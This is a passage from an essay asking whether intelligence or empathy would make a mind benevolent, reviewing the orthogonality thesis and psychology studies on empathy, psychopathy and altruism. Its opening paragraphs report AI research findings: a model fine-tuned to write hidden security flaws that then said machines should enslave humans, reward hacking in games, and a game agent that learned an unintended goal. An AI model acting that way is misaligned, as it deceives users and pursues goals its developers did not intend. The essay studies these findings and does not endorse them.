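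However, a machine with human origins could also take on bad human goals. Armstrong lists saints and firefighters among the people whose goals a machine might share, but also serial killers and the crowds who used to enjoy public executions. A machine that learns from what people have written learns about all of them. Jan Betley and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that further training can make a model act like the worse ones. They trained a version of GPT-4o, a language model from the company OpenAI, to write computer code with security flaws without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave hostile or dangerous answers about a fifth of the time, including that machines should enslave humans. The original model almost never did. Learning from human culture had given the model mostly decent behaviour, but a little more training was enough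 to disturb it.

Dung thinks the use of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for some results and not others, gives tentative support to the orthogonality thesis. A program can become superhumanly good at collecting points in a video game even if the best way to collect them is to go round in circles for ever. If developers change what they reward, the system will become skilled at that instead. But Dung leaves open whether every reward could teach a system to handle a wide range of complicated real tasks. The system may also end up pursuing something other than the reward. In a 2022 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, a program that had always found a coin at the right-hand end of a game level kept running to the right after the researchers moved the coin. It had become skilled at the game but had learned a goal that nobody intended.

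Armstrong finds no obvious link between scientific brilliance and goodness in humans. He contrasts the many decent scientists with Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate in physics who supported the Nazis, and Shirō Ishii, a microbiologist who ran Japan's lethal germ-warfare experiments on prisoners. One such case is enough to show that scientific ability doesn't guarantee benevolence in humans. But neither these examples nor Aaronson's list of scientists who opposed Hitler can settle whether scientific brilliance tends to go with goodness.

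### What if the mind is compassionate?

The orthogonality thesis is about intelligence, so how far it applies to an empathic mind depends on what "empathic" means. Cognitive empathy is a kind of prediction, which Bostrom's definition of intelligence includes. Affective empathy involves sharing a feeling as well as predicting it, and the thesis leaves open whether a mind can share another's agony without wanting it to end. Compassion includes a wish to relieve suffering, so calling a mind compassionate partly describes its goals. This is consistent with Bostrom's thesis, which allows for kind superintelligent minds as readily as ones that aim to count grains of sand.

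A claim that includes compassion from the start therefore avoids Bostrom's objection, but it no longer explains why the mind cares about anyone. The explanation presumably involves evolution and upbringing in people, but in a machine it would have to come from how its makers designed or trained it, or from some link between intelligence and caring that nobody has yet demonstrated. In an unusual case that Bostrom notes, an agent might have the final goal of being motivated by compassion, which would give it a reason to change its other goals. But such an agent already wants something better than paperclips, and that wish would also need explaining.

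Compassion can also be weak, or limited to a few people. A guard may pity a prisoner and still lock the door because he is afraid of losing his job. A general may care deeply about his own soldiers and use his intelligence to bring them home alive by shelling a town whose people he never thinks about.

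## Does sharing or understanding another's suffering make a mind care?

Compassion could do much to make a mind benevolent. Believers in complete empathy expect it to come from sharing other people's suffering, and White expects it to come from understanding that suffering in enough detail. Psychologists can test both ideas on people, but the results apply only to minds like ours.

### Batson's experiments with Elaine

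In 1981, Batson and colleagues at the University of Kansas described an experiment with 44 female students. Each student watched a recording that she believed was a live closed-circuit broadcast of another student, Elaine. Elaine was doing a memory task while receiving electric shocks, and visibly struggled with them. After two rounds, she explained that a horse had once thrown her against an electric fence, and that even mild shocks now upset her. The experimenter then asked the watching student whether she would take Elaine's place.

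A student who agreed to take the shocks might be concerned for Elaine, or she might just want to stop feeling upset. To separate these motives, Batson told half the students that they had to watch only two rounds, so they could refuse and leave. The others expected to watch all the remaining rounds if they refused. Someone who only wants to end her own distress can leave instead of taking the shocks, so she should help less often when leaving is easy. Leaving doesn't help someone who wants Elaine's suffering to stop, because the shocks will go on.

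Batson also varied how much the students were likely to care. Half read answers to a questionnaire that made Elaine's values and interests look much like their own, and half read answers that made her look very different. Earlier research suggested that people feel more concern for those who resemble them. These are the percentages who offered to take the shocks:

| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
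|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |

Students who thought Elaine was unlike them mostly left if they could. Those who thought she was like them mostly helped whether or not they could leave, as Batson expected of people who cared about her. But each percentage comes from only 11 students, and the experiment changed their feelings only indirectly. In a second experiment, Batson gave 48 women a placebo and told them that it would cause either uneasiness or a warm sensitivity. Women who attributed their uneasiness to the pill interpreted their remaining feelings as concern for Elaine, while those who attributed their warmth to it interpreted the rest as distress. When leaving was easy, 83 per cent of the women who attributed their uneasiness to the pill helped, compared with 33 per cent of those who attributed their warmth to it.

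Batson concluded that concern for someone gives people a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. His "Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans" (National Humanities Center, 2009) contrasts this with La Rochefoucauld's view that even the most disinterested love is a kind of bargain. But the motive can be weak. Batson's team called concern for others a fragile flower, easily crushed by self-concern, after a 1983 study in which students could take electric shocks in another person's place. When the shocks were described as clearly painful, even students who reported mainly concern tended to leave if they could.

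In-Mind's *Altruism* makes clear that these experiments measured compassion rather than shared feeling. The results therefore link compassion to helping but do not show that sharing a feeling produces compassion. The distressed students may have come closer to sharing Elaine's feelings, and most of them left. Pearce could reply that they were only mildly upset and could escape by walking out, whereas a mind that fully felt Elaine's pain would still feel it after leaving. That mind would have a reason to stop the shocks, but it would not be benevolent if it stopped them only to end its own pain.

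Critics have offered other selfish explanations. Compassionate people may help to avoid guilt or to feel proud of themselves, or they may expect to remain troubled by the thought of Elaine after they leave. In 2009, Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this last possibility by telling participants that a training technique would make them forget the person in need. Those who felt strong concern still helped.

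The social psychologist Robert Cialdini proposed the main rival explanation, which is that people who feel concern for someone also come to see that person as partly themselves. A student who helps Elaine is then, in a sense, helping herself. In studies from 1997, Cialdini and his colleagues asked people to imagine someone in need and found that concern no longer predicted helping once they controlled for this feeling of "oneness". Batson's group replied with experiments in which oneness did not explain the help. If Cialdini is right, the kindness of Pearce's ideal mind would also be a wider form of self-interest.

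### Can making people empathize make them help?

People who feel more concern help more, but natural kindness might explain both. To show that the feeling causes the help, experimenters have to change the feeling and see whether helping changes too. Batson's group often did this by asking participants to imagine how a person in need felt. McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough repeated a 1986 experiment of this kind with 280 students, who heard about a lonely stranger and could offer to help (*Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, 2024). The instructions affected what students said they felt, mostly in the expected direction, but had no significant effect on how much they helped. Students who felt more empathy still helped more. *Empathy and Prosocial Learning* describes a similar pattern in three experiments with 1,188 participants, who learned by trial and error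 which choices would benefit people in need. Raising or lowering their empathy made no difference to how well they learned.

These instructions mainly ask people to think about what someone is feeling. Helena Hartmann and colleagues at the University of Vienna tried to change how strongly people shared a feeling. In *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain* (2022), they gave 45 adults a fake painkiller that made them less sensitive to pain and compared them with 45 others. Participants could squeeze a handgrip to spare someone else painful shocks. The placebo group squeezed less hard, and chose to help less often when helping would do the least good. People who found the other person's pain more unpleasant also helped more often. This is some of the best evidence that shared feeling contributes to helping, but the placebo did not clearly reduce that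 unpleasantness, although earlier research had led Hartmann's team to expect that it would. The placebo may have reduced effort in another way.

Outside the laboratory, too, the result depends on which kind of empathy researchers measure. BPS Research Digest (2016) describes a staged bicycle accident in which people's empathy scores partly explained who helped. It contrasts this with laboratory studies in which the psychologist Paul Bloom and others found that concern predicted donations to charity, but sharing others' feelings did not. Anderson, Wondrash and Martingano (2025), in *The Relationship between Empathy and Charitable Giving*, likewise found in samples of 285 and 192 people that concern predicted how much people intended to give, but imagining another's point of view and recognizing emotions did not.

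Matthew Hornsey and colleagues at the University of Queensland combined studies of empathy and giving in *Meta-analyses on charitable giving clarify evidence for empathic and effective altruism* (2026). They found an average correlation of 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. More empathic people tend to give more, but the correlation is far too weak to show that empathic people must be generous.

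### Do psychopaths know but not care?

Psychopaths appear to be a counterexample to the claim that understanding other people is enough to make someone care about them. Many psychopaths read and manipulate others well, but clinicians diagnose them partly by their callousness and lack of remorse.

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), compared 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men without convictions in the Netherlands. Each man read 21 moral dilemmas and said whether he would do what each one described. In one, he could save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing a man off a footbridge to his death; in another, by throwing a switch that sent the trolley towards one person. Men in all three groups were more willing to do harm at a distance than with their own hands, with no significant difference between the groups.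 A questionnaire about stealing, keeping promises and similar matters did not distinguish the groups either.

Cima and colleagues did not measure anyone's concern for a victim, so their study did not test the claim in its title that psychopaths don't care. They inferred this from the psychopaths' crimes, callous personalities and unusually flat response to a stressful test. With only 14 psychopaths, the study could also have missed a difference between them and the other men. In four of the eleven dilemmas where harming one person would help others, the psychopaths said yes 20 to 40 per cent more often than the other men, but the answers varied so much that this could be chance. And the men were asked what they *would* do, which is not quite the same as what they thought was right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* found that these traits can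 affect what people choose without affecting what they judge to be right.

Larger bodies of evidence broadly agree with Cima's result. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgements. But people can give the usual answer without understanding why it is right. In older studies, adult psychopaths treated hitting a waiter and wearing pyjamas to a restaurant as the same kind of wrong, as if each merely broke a rule. Cima and colleagues object that those studies used stories written for children. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* criticises standard dilemmas for testing abstract principles, and reports that people with psychopathic traits do judge differently when asked whether it is acceptable to cause emotional distress.

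Sociopaths' understanding of distress seems to have gaps, which gives some support to Pearce's reply that they do not fully know what they do to others. But the gaps could result from not caring, because people learn less about things that don't interest them. A doctor who isn't interested in his patients' fears will soon know less about them than a nurse who is.

The measured link between psychopathic traits and cognitive empathy depends heavily on the test used. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* compared a questionnaire with a test in which people look at photographs, pick the emotion shown and rate how much they feel with the person. On the questionnaire, people with more psychopathic traits described themselves as worse at understanding others (a correlation of −0.55 after allowing for age and sex). In the photograph test they were about as accurate as other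 people (−0.04), though they reported sharing less of the emotion (−0.35). On the questionnaire, they may have rated how much they cared about other people's feelings rather than how well they understood them.

### What happens when psychopaths try to empathize?

Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) asked whether psychopaths can't share other people's feelings or just don't. They scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men while the men watched clips of one hand touching another lovingly, painfully, dismissively or neutrally. The men first watched the clips as they would watch a favourite film (Meffert, in Therapy Toronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy*). Then the researchers told them to feel with the people on screen. Finally, the men felt similar touches on their own hands, so the researchers could see which brain regions responded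 both to seeing touch and to feeling it.

During the first viewing, these regions responded less in the psychopaths than in the other men. When the researchers asked the men to empathize, much of the difference disappeared. Meffert's group concluded that psychopaths can share others' sensations but seldom do so spontaneously. If that is right, the capacity for affective empathy is not enough to make a mind care. The mind also has to use that capacity, and wanting to use it may already require some concern for the other person.

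Brain activity is indirect evidence of feeling, though, and *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls the interpretation somewhat speculative. Jean Decety and colleagues found a different result when they showed 121 prisoners pictures of injured hands and feet for *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (2013). When the most psychopathic prisoners imagined the injury happening to themselves, brain regions involved in pain responded normally, but these regions did not respond in the same way when they imagined someone else in pain. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* reports that imagining others in pain instead went with more activity in the ventral striatum, a region associated with reward.

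Meffert asked the men in one study to feel with someone, while Decety asked the men in the other to imagine someone's pain. Neither study tested whether the men then wanted to help. A response in the ventral striatum might mean that some of them enjoyed the picture, but the scans alone cannot show this because the region responds to many things besides pleasure.

### Sadists and "dark empaths"

Sadists seek out their victims' pain, unlike callous people, who may just not share it. *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (2013), by Erin Buckels and colleagues, tested for milder sadism among ordinary people. In the first study, 71 participants chose between killing bugs, helping to kill them, cleaning dirty toilets and enduring ice-cold water. About 27 per cent chose to kill, which meant dropping woodlice with names like Muffin into a coffee grinder that had secretly been made harmless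 to them. These participants scored highest on a sadism questionnaire, and the more sadistic of them enjoyed the task more. In a second study, participants could blast an opponent with loud noise, although the opponent never blasted them. People low in empathy were among those who used more noise when it was easy, but only the sadists were willing to do a boring task first to earn the chance.

How people treat woodlice may reveal little about how they treat people. *Sadism and Personality Disorders* reports that in later studies psychopathic coldheartedness was the main predictor of enjoying the grinder, and that people with high sadism scores do not always behave sadistically. *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* examined pleasure in human suffering more directly, by asking people to react to stories about emotional harm. Those who generally enjoyed others' emotional pain were more willing to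 inflict similar harm, even after the researchers controlled for empathy. Malice therefore seems to involve more than low empathy. Neither study measured whether sadists feel any of the pain they enjoy, which is what Pearce and his critics disagree about.

Nadja Heym and colleagues looked for people who combine malicious or selfish traits with empathy. In *The Dark Empath* (2021), they gave 991 people questionnaires about both kinds of empathy and the "dark triad" of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for gain). They used a statistical method for finding groups and identified one, about a fifth of the sample, that scored fairly high on both the dark traits and empathy. These "dark empaths" reported less aggression than people with dark traits and little empathy, but more indirect aggression, such as excluding people or making them feel guilty, than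 people without the dark traits.

The group is limited evidence against the view that empathic people cannot be cruel. Heym's team relied on self-reports, and manipulative people may claim empathy because it sounds attractive. The method used to group people also finds groups even where traits vary smoothly. Across many studies, people with stronger dark traits usually share others' feelings less, so the combination of dark traits and empathy is less common than the figure of a fifth might suggest. *Cold hearts and dark minds* reports average correlations with affective empathy of −0.35 for psychopathy, −0.29 for Machiavellianism and −0.13 for narcissism.

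### Empathy and aggression

Less empathic adults are only slightly more aggressive than others, which suggests that empathy does not reliably restrain people. David Vachon, Donald Lynam and Jarrod Johnson combined 86 studies of adults in *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression* (2014) and found an average correlation of −0.11, so differences in empathy accounted for about 1 per cent of the differences in aggression. The correlation was −0.20 for verbal aggression, −0.12 for physical aggression and −0.09 for sexual aggression.

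The studies mostly used questionnaires that often combined understanding, sharing and concern into one score. Few included questions about enjoying others' pain. Vachon and Lynam later designed a questionnaire that includes such questions, and it predicts aggression better than questions about ordinary empathy do. The earlier result may therefore be weak both because researchers asked the wrong questions and because empathy does little to restrain people.

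In *The relation between empathy and offending*, van Langen, Wissink and colleagues compared offenders with other people in 38 studies covering 6,631 participants. Offenders scored lower on both kinds of empathy, but the gap was larger for cognitive empathy (0.43 of a standard deviation) than for affective empathy (0.19). A defender of the claim could say that knowing what others feel matters more than sharing it. But since the photograph test and the questionnaire gave such different results for cognitive empathy, these figures may partly reflect how offenders describe themselves. The studies also count only convicted people as offenders, which leaves out many successful swindlers.

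### Autistic people and moral concern

The philosopher Jeanette Kennett used autism to argue that moral concern need not depend on empathy. In "Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency" (2002), she noted that autistic people often find it hard to tell what others think and feel, but many are conscientious and care a great deal about doing right. Psychopaths also seem to lack empathy, but they don't care about doing right. Kennett concluded that psychopaths must lack something else, which she thought was a concern to act on reasons, including those that other people's interests provide. An autistic woman who cannot guess that a remark has hurt her friend may still apologize when she finds out, and work out how to avoid doing it again. Kennett took her argument to support Kant's view that morality rests on reason over Hume's view that it rests on sympathy.

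Hume's defenders can answer that people who have difficulty reading feelings may still share them and feel compassion. In *Feeling, Caring, Knowing* (2010), Alice Jones and colleagues tested this difference in 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Boys with psychopathic tendencies could usually work out what others were thinking but reported little feeling for victims. Autistic boys had trouble working out what others were thinking but reported about as much feeling for victims as other boys did. So compassion may move the woman who apologizes once somebody tells her what she missed.

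Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014), in *Reply*, discuss evidence that autistic people's brains respond fairly normally to others' sensations when instructions encourage it, but not always otherwise. They describe the same pattern in psychopaths. If both groups can share others' sensations when asked to, that capacity does not explain why they differ so much in moral concern.

Kennett's argument is stronger as a point about the limits of empathy. *Empathy and moral motivation* lists moral rules that empathy would not motivate anyone to follow, such as dietary laws and codes of honour, though it accepts that empathy can support the central duties not to harm people and to help them. People may also act on reasons when feeling is absent, as when a tired nurse treats a rude patient properly because he needs it. But Kennett's example does not show that reasoning could lead a person who had never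 cared about anyone to start caring.

### People who feel the touch they see

If Pearce is right to take mirror-touch synaesthesia as his model of a mind that could not wantonly hurt anyone, people with the condition should be unusually kind. Michael Banissy and Jamie Ward reported in 2007 that ten such people scored higher than twenty others on questions about emotional reactions to people, but not on questions about understanding them. In 2016, Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues studied 46 people who said they had the condition. They did not score higher on empathy overall, and autism was more common among them than usual. Autistic people with the condition may feel a touch on another person's cheek without knowing what it means to that person.

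Kalliopi Ioumpa and colleagues (2019) also measured behaviour. Eighteen women whose synaesthesia had been confirmed with a test, and a similar number of other women, divided money between themselves and another player. The synaesthetes gave more. That fits Pearce's prediction, but the groups were small and the other player was not in pain. Feeling a touch is also different from feeling distress. Stuart Derbyshire and colleagues (in *The Neural Underpinnings of Vicarious Experience*) found that people who feel others' pain are also more likely to confuse themselves with others. Such confusion might make someone kinder, or it might make them look away.

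### Is evil a loss of empathy?

In *Zero Degrees of Empathy* (2011), Baron-Cohen explains cruelty as a failure of empathy. He proposes that scientists replace the word "evil" with "empathy erosion", because people can treat others as objects when their empathy fails. It may fail briefly, as in a rage, or permanently, because of genes, childhood neglect or brain damage. He accepts that autistic people can have difficulty with empathy without being cruel, and thinks many of them develop a strong moral code by looking for rules.

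The philosopher Peter Dews objects that empathy differs from moral goodness. A husband who empathizes with his wife, for example, may know exactly what to say to hurt her. Conscious Entities' *Dance with the Devil* reports this objection and Baron-Cohen's answer that the husband has only cognitive empathy. *Dance with the Devil* replies that empathy can go wrong in other ways. Feeling with a wicked person might lead someone to help him, and a dentist may work better without feeling a patient's every twinge.

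Baron-Cohen's distinction answers Dews's example but makes the theory less informative. He defines empathy as identifying what someone thinks or feels *and* responding with an appropriate emotion. If delight at another's pain is never appropriate, a sadist lacks empathy by definition, however vividly he feels what his victim feels. The theory may also be impossible to test. When a usually kind man commits an atrocity, Baron-Cohen can say that the man's empathy had switched off, but unless someone measured it at the time, the only evidence for that is the atrocity itself.

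The research suggests that a lack of empathy explains indifference better than it explains malice. Many callous people share less of what others feel, and this probably makes cruelty easier for them. But autistic people show that trouble understanding others need not make anyone cruel, and research on sadism suggests that some cruelty comes from enjoying others' suffering.

A better test of whether sharing suffering makes people care would combine Meffert's scans with Batson's easy exit. Researchers would ask psychopathic offenders to feel with a person in pain, confirm that they understood and shared the pain, and let them either make some sacrifice to help or leave without anyone knowing. If sharing the pain made them help even when they could end their own discomfort by leaving, Pearce's view would gain strong support, at least for human beings. If they reliably felt the pain and left,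 or chose to inflict more, then a person can share another's suffering without caring about it. The researchers would need to repeat the test with sadists, because a psychopath who left might only be indifferent, while a sadist who stayed to watch might feel the pain and want it to continue.

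## Does caring about individuals add up to benevolence?

Suppose someone passes that test. He feels a stranger's pain, could leave without anyone knowing, and stays to help. He clearly cares about her, but he may still neglect others who need the same help more, and his help may not be what she needs.

In *Four Motives for Community Involvement*, Batson, Ahmad and Tsang (2002) sort motives by their ultimate goals. Egoism aims at one's own welfare, altruism at the welfare of one or more other individuals, collectivism at the welfare of a group, and principlism at upholding a moral principle such as fairness. The students who took Elaine's shocks out of concern for her were altruists in this sense, but that concern gave them no particular reason to think about anybody else.

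### The child on the waiting list

Batson's group had already shown in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995) that altruism and fairness can conflict. Participants heard an interview with Sheri, a fictitious child with a terminal illness who was waiting for a drug that would improve the rest of her life but not cure her. Beforehand, the experimenters had asked some participants to imagine how Sheri felt, told others to be objective, and given the rest no instructions. After the interview, they offered participants the chance to move her up the waiting list, which they said would push back children who had waited longer or were more seriously ill. According to the philosopher Gregory Peterson's *Is My Feeling Your Pain Bad for Others?* (2017), 73 per cent of those who imagined her feelings moved her up the list, but only a minority of the others did.

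In another experiment for the same paper, participants acted as supervisors who assigned workers to tasks, and the experimenters led some of them to empathize with one worker. Those who favoured this worker still agreed with the other participants that favouritism was less fair and less moral. Batson concluded that concern for a person and the wish to be just are independent motives that sometimes work together and sometimes conflict.

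A believer in complete empathy can fairly answer that participants had heard from only one of the children, and might have felt most for the sickest if they had heard from all of them. But then someone who starts with no empathy and acquires it one person at a time may treat people worse along the way, since participants who felt little for any of the children mostly left the list unchanged.

Concern for one person can also override fairness at the helper's own expense. In *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions*, people dividing money with a stranger normally split it roughly equally. After the researchers led them to empathize with a stranger who was suffering, they gave away more than 70 per cent. No third person lost by this, whereas Sheri's supporters helped her by pushing other children back in the queue.

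### Empathy for one's own side

People tend to feel less for outsiders. *Empathy During Crises* reports that this happens even when researchers assign people to groups arbitrarily, and that in competitive settings people may enjoy the other side's pain. Peterson discusses a 2009 brain-imaging study in which white Americans and Chinese participants watched videos of a needle pricking people's cheeks. Regions associated with empathy responded more strongly when the person was of the participant's own race. But the strength of the response did not match how empathic participants said they were, and the study did not test whether they would treat anyone differently.

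In *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm*, Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2017) studied attitudes in real conflicts, namely those of Americans to Arabs, Hungarians to refugees and Greeks to Germans. In all three samples, people who felt more empathy for the outsiders were more willing to help them and less willing to see them harmed, while the opposite was true of people who felt more empathy for their own group. Both results held after the researchers controlled for how compassionate people were in general. These are correlations, and hostility might reduce empathy for outsiders as well as result from a lack of it. Still, they suggest that a campaign to make people more empathic could increase hostility if it mostly increased empathy for their own side.

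The gap between groups can shrink. In the *Minding the Gap* experiments, short descriptions that drew attention to people's minds made readers less biased towards their own group, but no more empathic overall. Batson's essay for the National Humanities Center describes a peace workshop for young people from groups in conflict. When young people were later paid to answer a questionnaire, those who had attended the workshop gave more of the money to poor children from the other group than those who hadn't.

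Empathy for someone in need can also turn people against someone else. In an experiment Anneke Buffone and Michael Poulin published in 2014, a stranger was to compete for a prize against someone short of money, and participants decided how much painfully hot sauce the stranger should eat first. Some participants who were led to empathize with the person short of money gave the stranger more sauce, although the stranger had done nothing wrong. The effect depended on which variants of certain genes participants carried, and genetic effects of this kind have often failed to replicate in larger samples.

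Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, argue that such aggression comes from a tit-for-tat instinct to punish anyone who harms the people we care about, not from empathy. In their view, empathy with the victim can amplify the anger, but empathy with the offender restrains it. The hot sauce experiment doesn't fit the punishment explanation well, since there was no offence to punish. It fits the claim about restraint better, because nobody had encouraged participants to think about how the competitor felt.

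### Bloom's and Prinz's case against empathy

Paul Bloom, in *Against Empathy* (2016), and Jesse Prinz, in two articles from 2011, argue that empathy is a bad guide to moral action. They mainly mean affective empathy. Bloom compares it to a spotlight because it focuses on a few people and leaves out everyone else. He says we cannot empathize with more than one or two people at once, so empathy does not grow with the number who suffer.

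His best-known example is Baby Jessica, a small child who fell down a well in Texas in 1987. The public sent over $700,000, according to *Sympathy and callousness* (2006), by the psychologist Deborah Small and her colleagues. Donors seem to respond less strongly as soon as there is a second child. In the first studies in *Compassion Fade*, people saw the photograph, name and age of either one needy child or two. Feelings were stronger and donations larger for one child.

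Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov found in 2005 that people would give more to help one identified child than a group of eight. Peterson doubts that this shows much about empathy, because the donors' own distress explained the difference better than their compassion did. He also points out that giving one child $80 may do as much good as giving eight children $10 each. That reasonably defends concentrating a fixed sum on one child, but these donors offered the eight children less in total.

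Bloom also objects that empathy focuses on what is happening now. Small (2010) argues that sympathy responds to changes in people's welfare rather than to how badly off they are. Most victims of the 2004 Asian tsunami had long been poor and malnourished, but they attracted the world's attention only when the wave struck. A mind that cared this way would send help after a flood but neglect the cheaper work that could have made people less vulnerable to it.

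Empathy may not lead to the right kind of help even for the person it focuses on. Jenkins (2019), in *Empathy affects tradeoffs between life's quality and duration*, asked people to imagine accident victims whom they could save only by letting the victims' suffering continue. Participants were more inclined to let a victim die if they had taken the victim's perspective, and more inclined to let a friend die than a stranger. Some victims would be grateful for this and others would be horrified, and feeling a victim's agony vividly does not tell you whether she would rather endure it and live.

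Prinz adds that empathy is a weak motive compared with anger, guilt and even a good mood. In one experiment he cites, people who had just found a dime in a phone booth were much more likely to help a passer-by who had dropped some papers. He recommends that we condemn types of action, such as theft and torture, without thinking about particular victims, because we might favour some over others.

Persson and Savulescu reply that empathy cannot be weak if it makes people push sick children down a waiting list. They also distrust anger, since parents can teach children to be outraged by harmless things such as working on Sundays. When a child is born with a painful disease, there is nobody to be angry with, and if we also avoid thinking about the child, it is hard to see what would make us help.

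### Is compassion any better?

Bloom would rather rely on compassion than on empathy, because he thinks compassion can extend to millions of malaria victims whose feelings nobody could share. Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and colleagues found in 2014 that training can separate empathy from compassion. They first trained people to share other people's suffering, and later to cultivate benevolence and friendliness while calmly concentrating. After each kind of training, participants watched films of everyday life and of people suffering. As Peterson describes the results, the empathy training made participants share more of the suffering and feel worse, while the compassion training gave them more positive feelings. The two kinds of training were also associated with activity in different brain circuits.

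This matters for Pearce's argument because it suggests that a mind could be warmly concerned about someone in agony without being in agony itself. But participants had trained in empathy first, so the study doesn't show that the empathy training was unnecessary. It also didn't measure helping. An earlier experiment by Susanne Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer did, and found that people trained in compassion helped strangers in a computer game more than people who had trained their memory.

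Compassion is still partial. Persson and Savulescu say that it is biased towards friends and single victims, just as empathy is. The waiting-list experiment supports them, because participants reported feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness. It is therefore at least as much evidence against Bloom's remedy as against affective empathy. Compassion also favours the young and the helpless. In a 2005 experiment by Batson and colleagues, students felt more concern for a child, a dog or a puppy in need than for a fellow student.

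### Can people choose whom to empathize with?

Prinz thinks empathy is biased by nature, and that we can no more overcome its limits than "ride a bicycle across the ocean". Peterson answers that Prinz and Bloom's case for giving up on empathy holds only if empathy is a fixed trait, and that training studies like Klimecki's show it isn't.

Persson and Savulescu explain how someone might correct her own empathy, which they define as imagining another's feelings. People often do this automatically, but they can also do it on purpose. A woman who hears that she will be in severe pain this evening imagines it at once and tries to prevent it. If the pain is a year away, she hardly imagines it, but she can remind herself that it will be just as bad when it comes, and then picture it deliberately. She can do the same for a stranger whose looks repel her. For a large group, she can imagine one member's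 suffering and remind herself that everyone else's is equally real. Persson and Savulescu admit that she will probably never care about everyone as much as she should.

The psychologist Jamil Zaki likewise argued, in "Empathy: A Motivated Account" (2014), that people approach or avoid empathy depending on what they want. A man may cross the road to avoid a beggar because he expects empathy to hurt or to cost him money. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne had tested a similar idea in 2011. Participants who expected to be asked for a donation felt less compassion for eight suffering children than for one, but those who expected no request did not. If people lose compassion for large groups partly to protect themselves, Bloom's spotlight is narrow partly because they keep it narrow. Beliefs about empathy may matter too. *Using performance art to promote intergroup prosociality* describes an experiment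 with 200 Americans. Researchers led some to believe that empathy is unlimited and others that it is limited, then showed them the stories of four Syrian refugees who had been tortured. The researchers' hypothesis was that people who think their empathy is limited will ration it, and that outsiders will lose most.

Reflection doesn't always make people care more. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small and her colleagues taught potential donors that people give more to a single identified victim than to the many victims they know only as statistics. Donors who learned this became more consistent, but they did so by giving less to the identified victim and no more to the others, so total giving fell. Persson and Savulescu could answer that these donors had only thought about the inconsistency and had not imagined what the other victims were suffering. But imagining that takes effort, and someone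 who makes the effort must already want to care about people she does not yet feel for.

### One vivid person and five faint ones

Reflection would have to correct a mind's tendency to give more weight to people it pictures more vividly. Suppose a mind can help either one person it pictures vividly or five people it pictures faintly. All six face the same harm, and help would prevent it completely. The mind multiplies the harm to each person by a weight, which is 1 for the vivid person and *w* for each faint person. Helping the one counts for 1 and helping the five counts for 5*w*, so the mind helps the five only if *w* is more than 0.2.

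| Weight of each faint person | Value of helping the five | Whom the mind helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | The one |
| 0.2 | 1 | Either |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | The five |
| 1 | 5 | The five |

More information need not change this. A mind may give each faint person a weight of 0.1 while knowing that there are five of them, what their names are, and exactly how much each will suffer. If it learns more about all six people and they all become twice as vivid, the vivid person still counts ten times as much as each of the others, so the mind still helps the one.

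Information could also make the five more vivid relative to the one. Once *w* is above 0.2, the mind chooses the five, but it will still choose the smaller group in other cases. If *w* is 0.9, it will help ten vivid people (a value of 10) rather than eleven faint ones (9.9), and if *w* is 0.99, a hundred vivid people rather than a hundred and one faint ones. Some choice like this remains for any *w* below 1. Unlimited information would therefore prevent every such reversal only if it made everyone equally vivid, as Firth stipulates for his ideal observer.

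A mind that noticed its bias could correct for it, but would do so only if it wanted everyone to count equally. That wish is a principle in Batson's sense, and a mind could care about each of the six separately without having it.

The outcome also depends on whether the weights become equal by rising or by falling. Suppose helping burdens the mind by 0.6 on the same scale, whoever it helps. With weights of 1 and 0.1, it helps the vivid person. If reflection raises all the weights to 1, it helps the five. If reflection lowers them all to 0.1, helping the five is worth only 0.5, so the mind is impartial but helps nobody, rather like Small's donors. Even a mind with equal weights might refuse to add up harms to different people, since impartial agents can disagree about whether to do so.

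### People who gave a kidney to a stranger

Some people seem to care about strangers much more equally than most of us do. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) studied 65 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger, comparing them with 176 members of the general public and 119 effective altruists, whose movement uses evidence to find out how to do the most good.

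The organ donors reported giving 10.5 per cent of their income to charity and the effective altruists 15.5 per cent, both well above the figure for the general public. In one task, participants chose between keeping a smaller sum of money and giving a larger sum to someone else, who might be close to them or a distant acquaintance. Both groups of altruists gave more than the public, and the organ donors gave the most. In another task, participants decided sixteen times how to divide money between a more effective and a less effective charity, and both groups chose the more effective one more often than the public did. The organ donors did this even though, when asked directly, they rated effectiveness as less important than the public did.

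The organ donors had more empathic concern than the general public, which is hard to reconcile with the view that empathy limits people's concern to those close to them. The effective altruists had about as much empathic concern as the public and were worse at recognizing emotions in written statements, but they did better on tests of reasoning. Law and colleagues also combined several measures into one empathy score, and people with higher scores did not do significantly worse than others in their group on any measure of altruism.

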